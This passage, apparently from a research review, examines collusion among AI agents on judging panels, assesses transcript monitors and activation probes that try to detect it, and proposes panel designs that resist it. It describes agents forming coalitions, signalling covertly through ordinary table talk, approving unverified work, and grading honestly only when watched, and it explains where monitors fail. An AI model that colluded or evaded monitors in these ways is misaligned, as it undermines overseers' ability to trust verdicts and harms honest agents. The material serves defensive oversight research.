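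The first version of the test discarded every pair of edits by a single agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents. No shuffle could produce more such pairs, which meant the test would have found significant coordination in any data. After the correction, Murtuza found the opposite pattern, with edits close together in time coming from the same agent more often than expected by chance. The agents did pass information to one another, but the timing of their edits wasn't evidence of it.

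If an overseer suspects that agents A and B have formed a coalition because they keep outvoting agent C, the pair should be tested on new cases, not on the votes that aroused the suspicion.

### Actions that favour a coalition

Agents that divide up work or resources can favour each other without casting a vote. *Colosseum* measures this in simulated workplaces where agents talk, then choose software tickets, schedule meetings or allocate hospital supplies. The agents share the task of earning the highest total reward. The researchers can calculate what any other set of choices would have earned, and so measure how far a result falls short of the highest possible total.

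Overall regret is the best possible total reward minus the actual total. An agent's own regret is the most it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same, minus what it did earn. Coalition advantage compares the two sides:

$$\text{coalition advantage} = \text{mean regret of the others} - \text{mean regret of the members}.$$

For example, A and B form a coalition, and C takes a poor ticket because A wrongly told it that a better one had gone:

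| Agent | Reward from its choice | Best reward available to it | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 5 |

The members' mean regret is 0.5 and C's is 5, so the coalition advantage is 4.5. If all three could have had their best tickets at once, the total would have been 28 instead of 22, so the overall regret is 6.

The measure is better at detecting bad choices than lost opportunities. If A had claimed C's best ticket first and the penalty for claiming a taken ticket were large, C might have had no better choice left, and its regret would then be zero.

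To use coalition advantage, an auditor must also already know who belongs to the coalition. On a panel of three, an auditor could try all three pairs, but the three advantages always add up to zero. In the example, they are 4.5 for A and B, −1.5 for A and C, and −3 for B and C. So some pair will appear to have an advantage unless all three agents have equal regret. An auditor who picks that pair after seeing the results repeats the error in Murtuza's first analysis.

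### Nineteen models with a private channel

In the main experiment in *Colosseum*, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without changing their task or suggesting that they collude. For each of 19 models, they compared ten matched set-ups with and without the channel. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. In a second version, the researchers also told the pair to maximise its own joint reward.

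| Change from the version without a private channel | Channel only | Channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Message score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The 11 models in the first column are weak evidence of collusion. If the channel had no effect and each of the 19 models were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about a third of the time. Across all 19, coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The average message score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The channel therefore changed the agents' messages, but the experiment didn't detect a general change in their actions.

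GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. The researchers extended its test to 50 set-ups and found a significant rise in coalition advantage. But they chose this model because its advantage had been high in the first ten, so the result needs a fresh test.

Even the rise in message scores doesn't necessarily mean that agents were colluding. In the published example from a pair without the instruction, one agent tells the other which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which is ordinary teamwork. The private channel also gave the pair an extra chance to talk, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication.

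### When messages and actions disagree

Comparing messages with actions gives four possible results:

| | Actions favour the pair | Actions don't favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Messages suggest collusion | Direct collusion | Collusion "on paper" |
| Messages look innocent | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

Two agents running on Kimi K2 had instructions to favour their coalition and made plans to do so, but gained little. The researchers then let the pair choose their tickets first, in case the other agents had been taking the good ones. The pair still gained little, although better tickets were available.

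In some models, coalition advantage rose without a matching rise in message scores, which the researchers interpret as hidden collusion. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since the average rise in advantage was indistinguishable from zero. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.24, also indistinguishable from zero. An overseer therefore can't substitute checking agents' messages for checking their actions, or the reverse.

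Mistakes by the AI judge probably don't fully explain the disagreement. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts, and the AI judge agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual person did. But the people agreed with one another less about plans to manipulate others than about whether collusion had occurred.

### What a transcript monitor can miss

A transcript monitor, usually another language model, looks for collusion in the agents' messages. It can find collusion only if the agents write it down and the monitor recognises what they mean. When Murtuza searched the wiki for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply", the search marked 33 of 13,692 edits as communication between agents. Murtuza then read samples and added words that the agents used, such as "relay" and "cohort", and a similar search marked 4,320 edits.

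In one test by Rose and colleagues, four agents played blackjack, and two of them secretly passed information through ordinary table talk. Claude models that read the transcripts couldn't distinguish these games from honest ones without examples of that kind of signalling. Given examples from a different collusion task, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 colluding games.

Transcript monitors can also fail when nobody has planned to hide anything. Rose and colleagues ran the setting, described earlier, in which two agents approve each other's work although they can't send each other enough evidence to check it. At least one agent broke the rule in 229 of 480 rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' stated reasons and later reflections and found mentions of collusion in only 2 of those 229 rounds. The agents may have judged poorly rather than colluded, so the figure doesn't show that they concealed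 a plan.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports almost the opposite for published episodes from the same kind of setting. A simple word-counting classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agents had openly discussed waiving the rule when they talked in their channel. The two teams used different episodes and read different messages, which may explain the disagreement. An overseer who reads only the reasons attached to the verdicts could miss an agreement that is plain in the preceding conversation.

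### Looking inside the models

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect a state such as collusion. Rose and colleagues built HELIOS, a framework that applies a probe to each agent and combines the results to judge the group. To train the probe, they recorded activations from agents that were colluding and agents that weren't, then found the direction that best separated the two sets. An agent's suspicion score is how far its activations point in that direction.

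Combining the scores is difficult because the overseer doesn't know which agents might be colluding. If it knew the pair and how collusion would change the pair's scores, the best possible test would compare how likely the observed scores are if that pair is colluding with how likely they are if nobody is. But n agents can form 2ⁿ − n − 1 different groups of two or more, which is 4 groups for three agents, 11 for four and 247 for eight, and the best test for one group may not be the best for another.

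Two of the rules that Rose and colleagues tried show the problem. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score in the group. Deception Split assumes that two of four agents are colluding and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

| Agents' scores | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.3, 0.1, −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

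Peak Suspicion ranks the second group as more suspicious, and Deception Split ranks the first group as more suspicious. Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best for every possible coalition and doubt that one exists. A rule that compares panel members with one another also has no honest members to use for comparison if everyone on the panel is colluding.

They tested five rules on NARCBench, a benchmark they designed to see whether a detector trained on one task works on others. The training task has 50 committee scenarios, each run once with two colluders among four agents and once with none. The colluders receive a secret instruction and a private channel. The new tasks are six kinds of teamwork, including code review and news writing, and the blackjack game. This table gives the AUROC of the worst and best rule for each model:

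| Model | Committee votes | Six new tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 (three tasks) | 0.40–0.99 |

The best result for each model is impressive, especially in blackjack, where the transcript monitors failed. But an overseer has to choose a rule before knowing which one will work. The rule that scored 0.99 on blackjack with GPT-OSS scored 0.48 on the six new tasks with Qwen3-32B. Deception Split, the best rule on those tasks with Qwen3-32B, scored 0.40 on blackjack with GPT-OSS.

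A detector with a high AUROC can also be a poor alarm. An overseer who runs thousands of honest panels needs false accusations to be rare, so recall at 1% false alarms is more informative. This is the share of real cases that a detector catches when its threshold is set so that 1% of innocent cases raise an alarm. On the six new tasks with Llama 3.1, the best rule had a recall of only 0.38 at that threshold. This number is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 2.8%.

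Detection was harder in larger groups. With eight Qwen3-32B agents instead of four, AUROC on the six new tasks ranged from 0.42 to 0.74, though detection on blackjack remained almost perfect. When agents approved each other's unverified work without being told to collude, three of the five rules did no better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73.

### Whether the probes detect collusion or an instruction

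In the committee and blackjack tests, probes seemed to detect collusion even when it left no clear trace in the messages. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman argue that the probes mostly detect that an agent has been told to collude. Every colluder in NARCBench had received such an instruction and no honest agent had, so a probe could get a perfect score without detecting anything about what the agent decided to do.

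Their own benchmark reuses the 50 committee scenarios and adds the code-review task described earlier. Its agents, mostly copies of Qwen3-14B, talk for four rounds before they vote. The agents that refuse to collude receive the same instruction as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they have decided against it. These agents test whether a method detects collusion itself, because a method that only detects the instruction should flag them too.

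Test results also depend on when the detector gives its score. NARCBench scored its committees after the vote, when the result was already in the record. On the new committee task, a rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 without using a model. Before the vote, the rule had no votes to check and caught nobody. Two language models that read the public discussion reached 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt before the vote, whether or not the colluders carry it out.

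With this change, a probe built with the NARCBench recipe distinguished colluders from agents that refused with an AUROC of 0.46, which is no better than guessing. A reconstruction of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Four surface features, such as message length and speaking order, separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.883 but barely separated them from refusers.

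Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe that treated refusers as innocent. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, and caught 86% of collusion attempts at 1% false alarms. But the sentence about refusing was still in the refusers' prompts, so the probe might have learned to recognise it. When the researchers removed the instruction, the refusal and the private messages and rescored the same public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61.

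This drop is strong evidence that the probe relied on the instruction, but it may overstate the effect. Removing part of the prompt also gives the probe inputs unlike any it was trained on, and that alone could lower its performance. The drop was smaller in other tests, where AUROC without the instruction was 0.75 on code review, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. The instruction therefore accounted for most of the signal, but not all.

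Some colluders received the instruction but neither agreed to a plan in private nor voted for it. The stronger probe still flagged 59% of these cases, compared with 90% of cases in which colluders acted on the instruction. An overseer who used this probe to decide which agents to punish would often punish agents that had done nothing wrong.

The probes' successful transfer between tasks in NARCBench doesn't prove that they detect collusion itself. Rose and colleagues cite it as evidence that the probes don't just pick up quirks of the prompts. But the colluders in the new tasks had also received secret instructions, so a probe that recognises such instructions in many different wordings would transfer too.

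### Collusion that nobody voices in public

The probe's large lead over transcript monitors can also mislead. In 57% of the committee attempts and 52% of the code review attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. A monitor that looks for such arguments cannot detect those attempts, however capable it is.

To estimate the most a monitor could detect from the public record, Mohsin and Rahman gave a classifier the option each agent had supported in every public message. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 5% of committee attempts, compared with 86% for the stronger probe. This result is a ceiling only for monitors that rely on stated positions, although Mohsin and Rahman treat it as one for any monitor that reads the public record. One of their language-model judges caught 25%, and a classifier that counted words caught 20%, presumably by using other cues in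 the text.

Silent attempts were also less likely to succeed. In the study, an attempt succeeds when every colluder votes for the chosen option. Only 19% of successful attempts were silent, which implies that about 14% of silent attempts succeeded, compared with about 78% of the others. On a panel of three, however, two colluders who carry out a silent plan win the verdict without having to persuade anyone, so their public messages may contain no argument that a monitor could flag.

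### Detecting a decision or a hidden goal

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving agents the same collusion instruction and telling them that they could choose whether to join. By the study's broader count, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to separate the two groups can't rely on the instruction, because both received it. The activations contain some trace of the decision, since in the harder test, with the instruction removed, this probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the probe trained on instructed colluders.

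The decision probe is still a weak alarm. Its best version caught 45% of committee attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If 50 of every 10,000 panels contained a coalition, the probe would catch about 22 of them and falsely flag about 100 honest panels, so fewer than one alarm in five would be correct. Training it on more examples of agents that joined coalitions didn't help. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly in private, which suggests that it partly detects private agreement of any kind.

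In a final test, no prompt mentioned collusion. Instead, the researchers trained some models on replies from colluders, so that these models learned to push for the wrong option, and trained others on replies from honest agents. In a pilot, the first group voted for the wrong option 96% of the time and the second group never did.

The probe trained on instructed colluders separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe reached 0.928. Both also worked on messages written before any colluder had argued for the wrong option in public. On messages written before the colluders had argued for it in public or in private, the first probe still reached 0.970, but the decision probe fell to 0.668 and may have done no better than chance.

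This shows that the probes can detect something other than an instruction in the prompt. That may be the goal, or a trace that the colluders' writing style left in the trained models. The test also covered only ten scenarios. Neither probe worked as an alarm without adjustment. At the old threshold, the first flagged every colluding group but also 21% of the honestly trained ones, while the decision probe flagged no honest groups but only 14% of the colluding ones.

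The earlier claim is reduced to a narrower one, that probes can often detect when an agent holds a collusive goal it hasn't refused. Mohsin and Rahman favour this interpretation but say they haven't tested it directly. One of their experiments gives it some support. When they erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations, successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction had no such effect.

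Such a probe could be useful when the overseer can't see the instruction, for instance if an outsider has slipped one into an agent's input. An overseer who can read the prompts can find the instruction directly. There is much weaker evidence that a probe can detect a coalition that forms without any instruction. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on the published episodes of agents that came to approve each other's unverified work, while counting words scored 0.89.

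## Design choices that expose or discourage coalitions

Current detectors miss many coalitions and wrongly flag many honest panels, so an overseer can't rely on them alone. But the overseer also sets the panel's rules, and can choose rules that reduce what a coalition gains, make it fail more often or expose it sooner.

### Forbidding collusion and punishing it

The cheapest rule is an instruction not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared such an instruction with enforced penalties in a simulated market. Two language-model agents ran rival firms that could each make the same two goods. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but both could profit by dividing the market so that each made mostly one good. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each set of rules:

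| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rule against collusion | 50.0% |
| A written ban in each agent's prompt | 44.4% |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% |

The gap between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. One model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with the ban than without it. A ban alone adds no penalty and doesn't make exposure more likely, so agents that would benefit from a pact without the ban would still benefit with it.

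In the third version, a program monitored the firms' output and fined them between 35% and 100% of a round's profits. It issued 427 fines and penalised or warned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. It also sent the agents a notice each round about what it was monitoring and how to regain good standing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. The program tracked much the same market statistics that the researchers used to score collusion, and the agents may have learned to keep those statistics low.

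A panel is harder to police than this market. The program could calculate what competing firms would have produced, but an overseer usually doesn't know which verdicts are false.

### Known-answer cases as a deterrent

An overseer can get that evidence by mixing known-answer cases into the panel's ordinary work, including sound changes under C's name and faulty ones under A's and B's. In the pact described earlier, each partner gains 10 from a false verdict and would earn 3 by voting honestly. Suppose 15% of cases are tests that A and B can't recognise, and the overseer fines each of them 40 whenever both get a test wrong. If they vote falsely in every case, each partner earns

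$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 40 = 2.5.$$

Honest pairs also pay the fine. If two honest judges both err in 4% of cases, it costs each of them 0.15 × 0.04 × 40 = 0.24 per case, leaving each with 2.76, still slightly more than they would earn from the pact.

Expulsion would be too harsh a penalty for one joint error, because an honest pair would have about a 45% chance of making one on a test within 100 cases. An overseer can therefore fine agents on weak evidence, but should expel them only after a statistical test over many cases. The program in the market study similarly refused 244 requests to suspend a firm because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough.

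The main drawback is that 15% of the panel's work produces no verdict the overseer needs. The tests also have to look real, since some models in the peer-preservation study graded accurately only when they believed someone was monitoring them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adapts methods that regulators use against human cartels, but doesn't test them. It recommends choosing some audits at random, so that agents can't learn when to behave well. Researchers have used known-answer cases to measure dishonest judging, but the case for using them as a deterrent rests on calculations like the one above.

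### Drawing jurors at random

A and B can plan around a fixed trio because they know they will judge every change together. The overseer could instead put A, B and C in a pool of 12 agents and, for each change, draw three jurors at random from the 11 that didn't write it. A and B would then both judge C's change only 5.5% of the time.

Hiding the jurors' identities weakens the pact further. When A is on C's jury, B is also on it only 20% of the time. If A can't tell when B is there, it has to vote falsely every time to keep its promise, and the other 80% of the time the other two jurors will outvote it if they judge correctly. A's average gain from a false vote is then 0.2 × 10 = 2, less than the 3 it would earn by voting honestly, so the pact leaves its members worse off even if the overseer never exposes it.

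The overseer should draw the jury only after the author has submitted a final version. If A could see the jury, withdraw its change and resubmit it, B's chance of getting a seat at least once would rise from 27% with one draw to 80% with five. Saboteurs in the simulation by Za and colleagues used a similar freedom, requesting fellow saboteurs as reviewers more often than would happen by chance.

Computer-science conferences have a similar problem, because many of their reviewers are also authors. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review, and members of a collusion ring can bid for one another's. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested whether algorithms could find such rings using only the bids and the lists of authors. It used two datasets, one of real bids from a 2021 conference (596 reviewers and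 526 papers) and one of synthetic bids (2,483 reviewers and 2,446 papers). The researchers treated all these bids as honest, then created rings by picking authors at random and adding bids between them.

The detection algorithms did poorly on small rings. When ten reviewers bid on all of one another's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects had an average overlap of 31% with the true ring. Naming 11 reviewers, five of them in the ring, would give that score. Rings that escaped detection still got a member assigned to as many as 30% of their papers in one dataset and 24% in the other. Honest reviewers also form groups that bid heavily on one another's papers, so bids alone can't always distinguish these groups from rings.

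These results don't transfer directly to AI agents. The study covered bids rather than verdicts, and nobody knows how real rings bid. An overseer of AI agents also has better tools than a conference does, such as giving the same case to a judge twice under different names. Still, it makes sense to limit what colluders can arrange if an overseer can't reliably identify them.

Some conferences already limit who can review whose papers. Jecmen and colleagues report that in 2021 AAAI, a large AI conference, barred pairs of reviewers from reviewing each other's papers. Others have proposed making the assignments partly random. Such limits can lower review quality somewhat, because papers don't always go to the best-suited reviewers.

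An overseer can't ban mutual review in a fixed trio, because each agent has to judge the other two. If each of n agents needs two reviewers, the overseer has to make 2n assignments. Under the ban, each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of agents can supply only one assignment, so the overseer needs at least five agents. Even then, agents can trade favours in a circle, with A helping B, B helping C and C helping A.

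### Jurors with no stake, and jurors of different kinds

Choosing jurors at random stops protecting a society of agents when the coalition is large enough. EconoTimes reports that in Google DeepMind's society, independent and police juries resisted a coalition of about half the agents better than peer juries did. Jurors with no stake in a verdict gain from it only if someone pays them.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) offers related evidence from a market in which 18 language-model agents bartered goods. An agent could cheat by taking goods without delivering its own. The best of the eight set-ups compared let traders hand a deal to a neutral mediator. Ng and Shen's strongest attack cut honest agents' gains by 13.3% but didn't stop the trade. However, the mediator was a program with fixed rules, so nobody could bribe it or appeal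 to its loyalty. A language model acting as a juror may be easier to sway, even if it has no stake at the start.

Who appoints the judges also matters. Figure skating judges, who were chosen by their national federations, appeared to trade votes and score in blocs. Ski jumping chose its judges centrally, and they tended to compensate for one another's national bias. An overseer who lets each coding agent's supplier also supply a juror would repeat figure skating's arrangement.

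Using several model families mainly protects a panel from shared mistakes, and this benefit can outweigh a loss of skill. A panel on which A and B are copies that always vote alike is only as accurate as A. Suppose A and C are each right 90% of the time. If an independent judge that is right with probability b replaces B, the panel is right with probability

$$0.81 + 0.18b.$$

This is above 90% whenever b is above one half, so even a mediocre replacement improves the panel, provided its mistakes are independent of the others'.

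The evidence that mixed families prevent collusion is weaker. In the market study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, ungoverned pairs from different families had an average collusion score of 3.22 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model. By contrast, Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which increasing the number and variety of agents reduced collusion among language models. The market study included only pairs, so diversity may still help in larger groups.

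### Hiding votes until all jurors have voted

A juror that sees the others' votes before casting its own may simply copy them. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, simulated 100 agents that decide which entries to accept into a shared knowledge base. Five reviewers judged each entry, and reviewers with a better record had more weight. The simulation measured precision, the share of accepted entries that were good:

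| Voting system | Precision with 40% honest agents | Precision with 25% honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes, hidden until all are cast | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Weighted votes, visible during voting | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Unweighted majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |

Johnson removed the system's features one at a time and found that hiding the votes raised precision the most, by 8.2 points in the milder scenario and 8.6 in the harsher one. When votes were visible, the weighted system did worse than an unweighted majority.

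The simulated agents followed fixed rules and didn't use language models. One in ten was programmed to copy the reviewer with the best record, which it couldn't do when votes were hidden. These rules largely determined the direction of the result, and its size depends on the assumed mix of agents. Experiments by De Marzo and colleagues showed that real language models do follow visible majorities. But hiding votes during the ballot can't stop two agents from voting together if they have already agreed how to vote.

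Weighting votes by past record could strengthen a pact. In Johnson's system, a reviewer gains reputation by voting with the final decision. If A and B had a pact on a panel of three, they would gain weight each time they outvoted C, and C would lose weight.

### Secret and recorded ballots

The overseer also has to decide who sees the votes after the count. If the overseer publishes them with names, anyone can see that A and B keep siding against C. But A can also check whether B kept its promise, and an outside briber can check whom to pay. If nobody records who voted which way, a pact is harder to enforce, but the overseer can't find the bloc.

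After vote-trading scandals in figure skating at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. It wanted to disrupt deals between judges, but the change also made it harder for outsiders to monitor them. Zitzewitz (2014), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, measured how much skaters benefited from having a judge from their own country on the panel, before and after the reform. This advantage grew slightly after the reform.

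The result counts against anonymity as a remedy, but it doesn't show that anonymity failed to reduce vote trading. The home-country advantage includes both a judge's own favouritism and any votes the judge obtained from others, so trading could have fallen while favouritism rose. The union also changed other parts of the judging system at the time. Human judges can tell each other in private how they voted, while an overseer can control much more of what AI agents learn.

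An overseer can get most of the benefits of both systems by hiding the votes from the agents but keeping a record with names:

| Who sees the votes after the count | Can A check B's promise? | Can the overseer find a bloc? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with names | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody; only the verdict is known | Sometimes, from the verdict | No |
| Only the overseer, with names | Sometimes, from the verdict | Yes |

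The verdict can tell A whether B kept its promise when the third juror's vote is predictable, as it was in the earlier example of traded favours. The overseer can make broken promises harder to identify by deciding some cases personally without telling the agents which ones. Suppose A and B have agreed to reject C's sound change, and the third juror is sure to approve it. The overseer settles 20% of cases personally, always correctly, and A thinks there is a 5% chance that B will break its promise. If C's change passes, either B broke the promise or the overseer stepped in. The chance that B broke it is

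$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 21\%.$$

If A ends the pact whenever this happens, it will usually abandon a loyal partner, but if A overlooks it, B can break promises and still receive favours. The measure takes human time, but each decision also serves as an audit of the panel.

Agents may also try to prove their votes to each other, and commit-reveal schemes, a common way of hiding votes, would help them do it. Each juror combines its vote with a secret random string and publishes a scrambled version, called a hash, from which nobody can work out the vote. When voting closes, the jurors reveal their votes and strings, and anyone can check them against the hashes. This prevents copying, and nobody has to trust a central vote counter.

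But if the overseer wants the votes to stay secret after the count, the hash becomes a receipt, because B can privately send A its vote and its string, and A can check them against the published hash. Johnson also allows a simpler method, in which a central program collects the votes and withholds them. That method creates no receipt, so it suits a panel that may contain a pact, but the overseer also has to stop jurors from showing one another their logs. Everyone else must trust the overseer's count, which could be a problem when several organisations share a panel.

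### Reports and readable messages

The overseer can also use its record of votes to check accusations. Suppose A reports that B has agreed to reject C's work. The overseer can ask A to predict B's votes, then give B three sound changes under C's name. If B is honest and wrongly rejects 20% of sound work, a prediction that B will reject all three will come true only 0.8% of the time. A and B could still stage a pact to collect the reward, so the earlier limit on the reward's size still applies.

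Idowu and colleagues propose giving the largest benefit to the first agent to report collusion and less to those that follow, as competition authorities do with cartels. Each partner then has a reason to report before the other does. But Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could take turns colluding and reporting, or punish agents that report them. An agent might also collude without representing what it does as collusion, and would then have nothing to report. Two agents that have drifted into approving each other's work without reading it might be an example.

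Some agents report misconduct without a reward, as the objectors in Google DeepMind's first society did, but they reported cheating by others. Their behavior doesn't show whether a language model would report its own pact for a reward, and the payments worked out earlier are based on theory.

The overseer can also read the agents' messages to one another. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging messages, actions, and everything agents read from or write to memory. Logs are useful for investigating a suspicion, but monitors that read transcripts miss many pacts, particularly when agents don't state their plans in plain words.

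Restricting what agents can send each other is a stronger measure. For example, a juror might be allowed to submit only a fault, its location and the evidence for it. This can reduce accuracy, as it did when Wang and colleagues replaced discussion with a majority vote. A compromise is to have jurors privately submit their findings and a provisional vote, discuss the case in a channel the overseer can read, and then vote again in private. The overseer can then investigate any juror that reported a serious fault but later voted to approve without giving a reason.

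Limiting messages can't close every channel, because agents may still signal through the timing or order of their actions. Idowu and colleagues also note that such limits can make it harder to report collusion. Agents therefore need a channel to the overseer that other agents can't monitor.

### Supermajorities, human decisions and appeals

On a panel of three, the only supermajority is a unanimous vote. The overseer can require one for approval only, or for any verdict at all, with a human deciding whenever the jurors disagree. If the jurors are independent and each is right 80% of the time, and the human is always right, the rules compare as follows:

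| Rule | Sound changes approved | Faulty changes approved | Cases a human decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two votes decide | 89.6% | 10.4% | None |
| Approval needs three votes | 51.2% | 0.8% | None |
| Three votes decide; a human settles the rest | 99.2% | 0.8% | 48% |

Requiring unanimous approval stops A and B from passing faulty work over an objection. But it gives every juror a veto, so one hostile juror can block C's work or demand something in return for its vote.

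If a single dissent sends the case to a human, no pair of jurors can impose a verdict on the third. The human would have to decide nearly half of all cases, or about 14% if each juror is right 95% of the time. The human should see the jurors' arguments but not how many jurors support each side, because a busy reviewer who always sided with the larger group would restore majority rule.

Appeals take less human time because they happen only when someone asks for one. The overseer can discourage hopeless appeals by penalizing those that fail. If C gains 8 from approval and loses 2 from a failed appeal, it should appeal whenever its chance of winning is above 20%. In Johnson's protocol, a dispute over accepted work goes to a larger group of fresh reviewers. An arbiter can then check whether the process was fair, and a human handles any remaining challenge. The simulation didn't include the arbiter.

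Appeals by authors can correct false rejections but not false approvals. If the panel passes A's faulty change, A has no reason to appeal. The overseer can catch that error only through a dissenting juror, a report or an audit.

### A new panel for A, B and C

Suppose the overseer adds nine agents to A, B and C, making a pool of four agents from each of three model families. The new panel works like this:

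1. An author submits a final version of its code. The overseer then draws one juror from each family, never choosing the author.
2. Each juror reads the code in a new conversation, without the names of the author or the other jurors, and without being told what a rejection would lead to.
3. The jurors submit findings and provisional votes, discuss the case in a channel that the overseer can read, and cast final votes in private. Only the overseer sees who voted which way.
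4. A unanimous vote decides the case, and a human settles any disagreement. An author can appeal a unanimous rejection.
5. About 15% of cases are known-answer cases. A joint error brings a small fine, while expulsion requires a statistical test and a human's approval.
6. Any agent can privately report a pact, and the overseer pays only if the report passes a test.

The overseer also stops ranking agents by how often they vote with the majority or how often their work passes. It judges jurors by their votes on cases with known answers, and authors by code that a human has checked. Otherwise A and B could still get C replaced by outvoting it or rejecting its code.

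If A and B belong to the same family, they never sit on the same jury. Otherwise, they are both on the jury for C's change at most 8.3% of the time, and they can reject it without involving a human only if the third juror also errs. If jurors err 20% of the time, the chance that both happen is at most 1.7%. When A submits a faulty change, B is on the jury at most a third of the time, and the other two jurors must both miss the fault. All of this happens at most 1.3% of the time if the two jurors' errors are independent, or 4% if they both miss the same 12% of faults.

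The evidence for the individual measures is uneven:

| Measure | Tests with language models | What still rests on theory or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced penalties | Cut severe collusion in a two-firm market | Their effect on voting panels |
| Random juries | Peer juries failed against a coalition of about half a society | Their protection against a single pair |
| Jurors with no stake | Did better than peer juries in the same society | How well they resist bribes |
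| Mixed families | Mixed results on collusion; errors overlap across families | How much they weaken a voting pact |
| Votes hidden during the ballot | Models follow visible majorities | The gain of 8.2 to 8.6 points, from rule-following agents |
| Named votes that only the overseer sees | None | The argument about promises, with indirect support from figure skating |
| Known-answer cases | Used to measure dishonest judging | Their power to deter it |
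| Rewards for reporting | Some agents report others without pay | Whether a reward breaks a pact |
| Readable channels | Monitors catch some collusion and miss much of it | Whether restricting messages prevents pacts |
| Human decisions after a split vote | None | The arithmetic of unanimous votes |

An overseer with only agents A, B and C can't draw random juries, but can still adopt several of the easier measures, such as hiding the votes, recording them and testing the agents on cases with known answers. If authors can't vote on their own work and a human settles ties, A and B are still the only agents judging C's work, so C's main protection on a panel this small is the right to appeal to a human.
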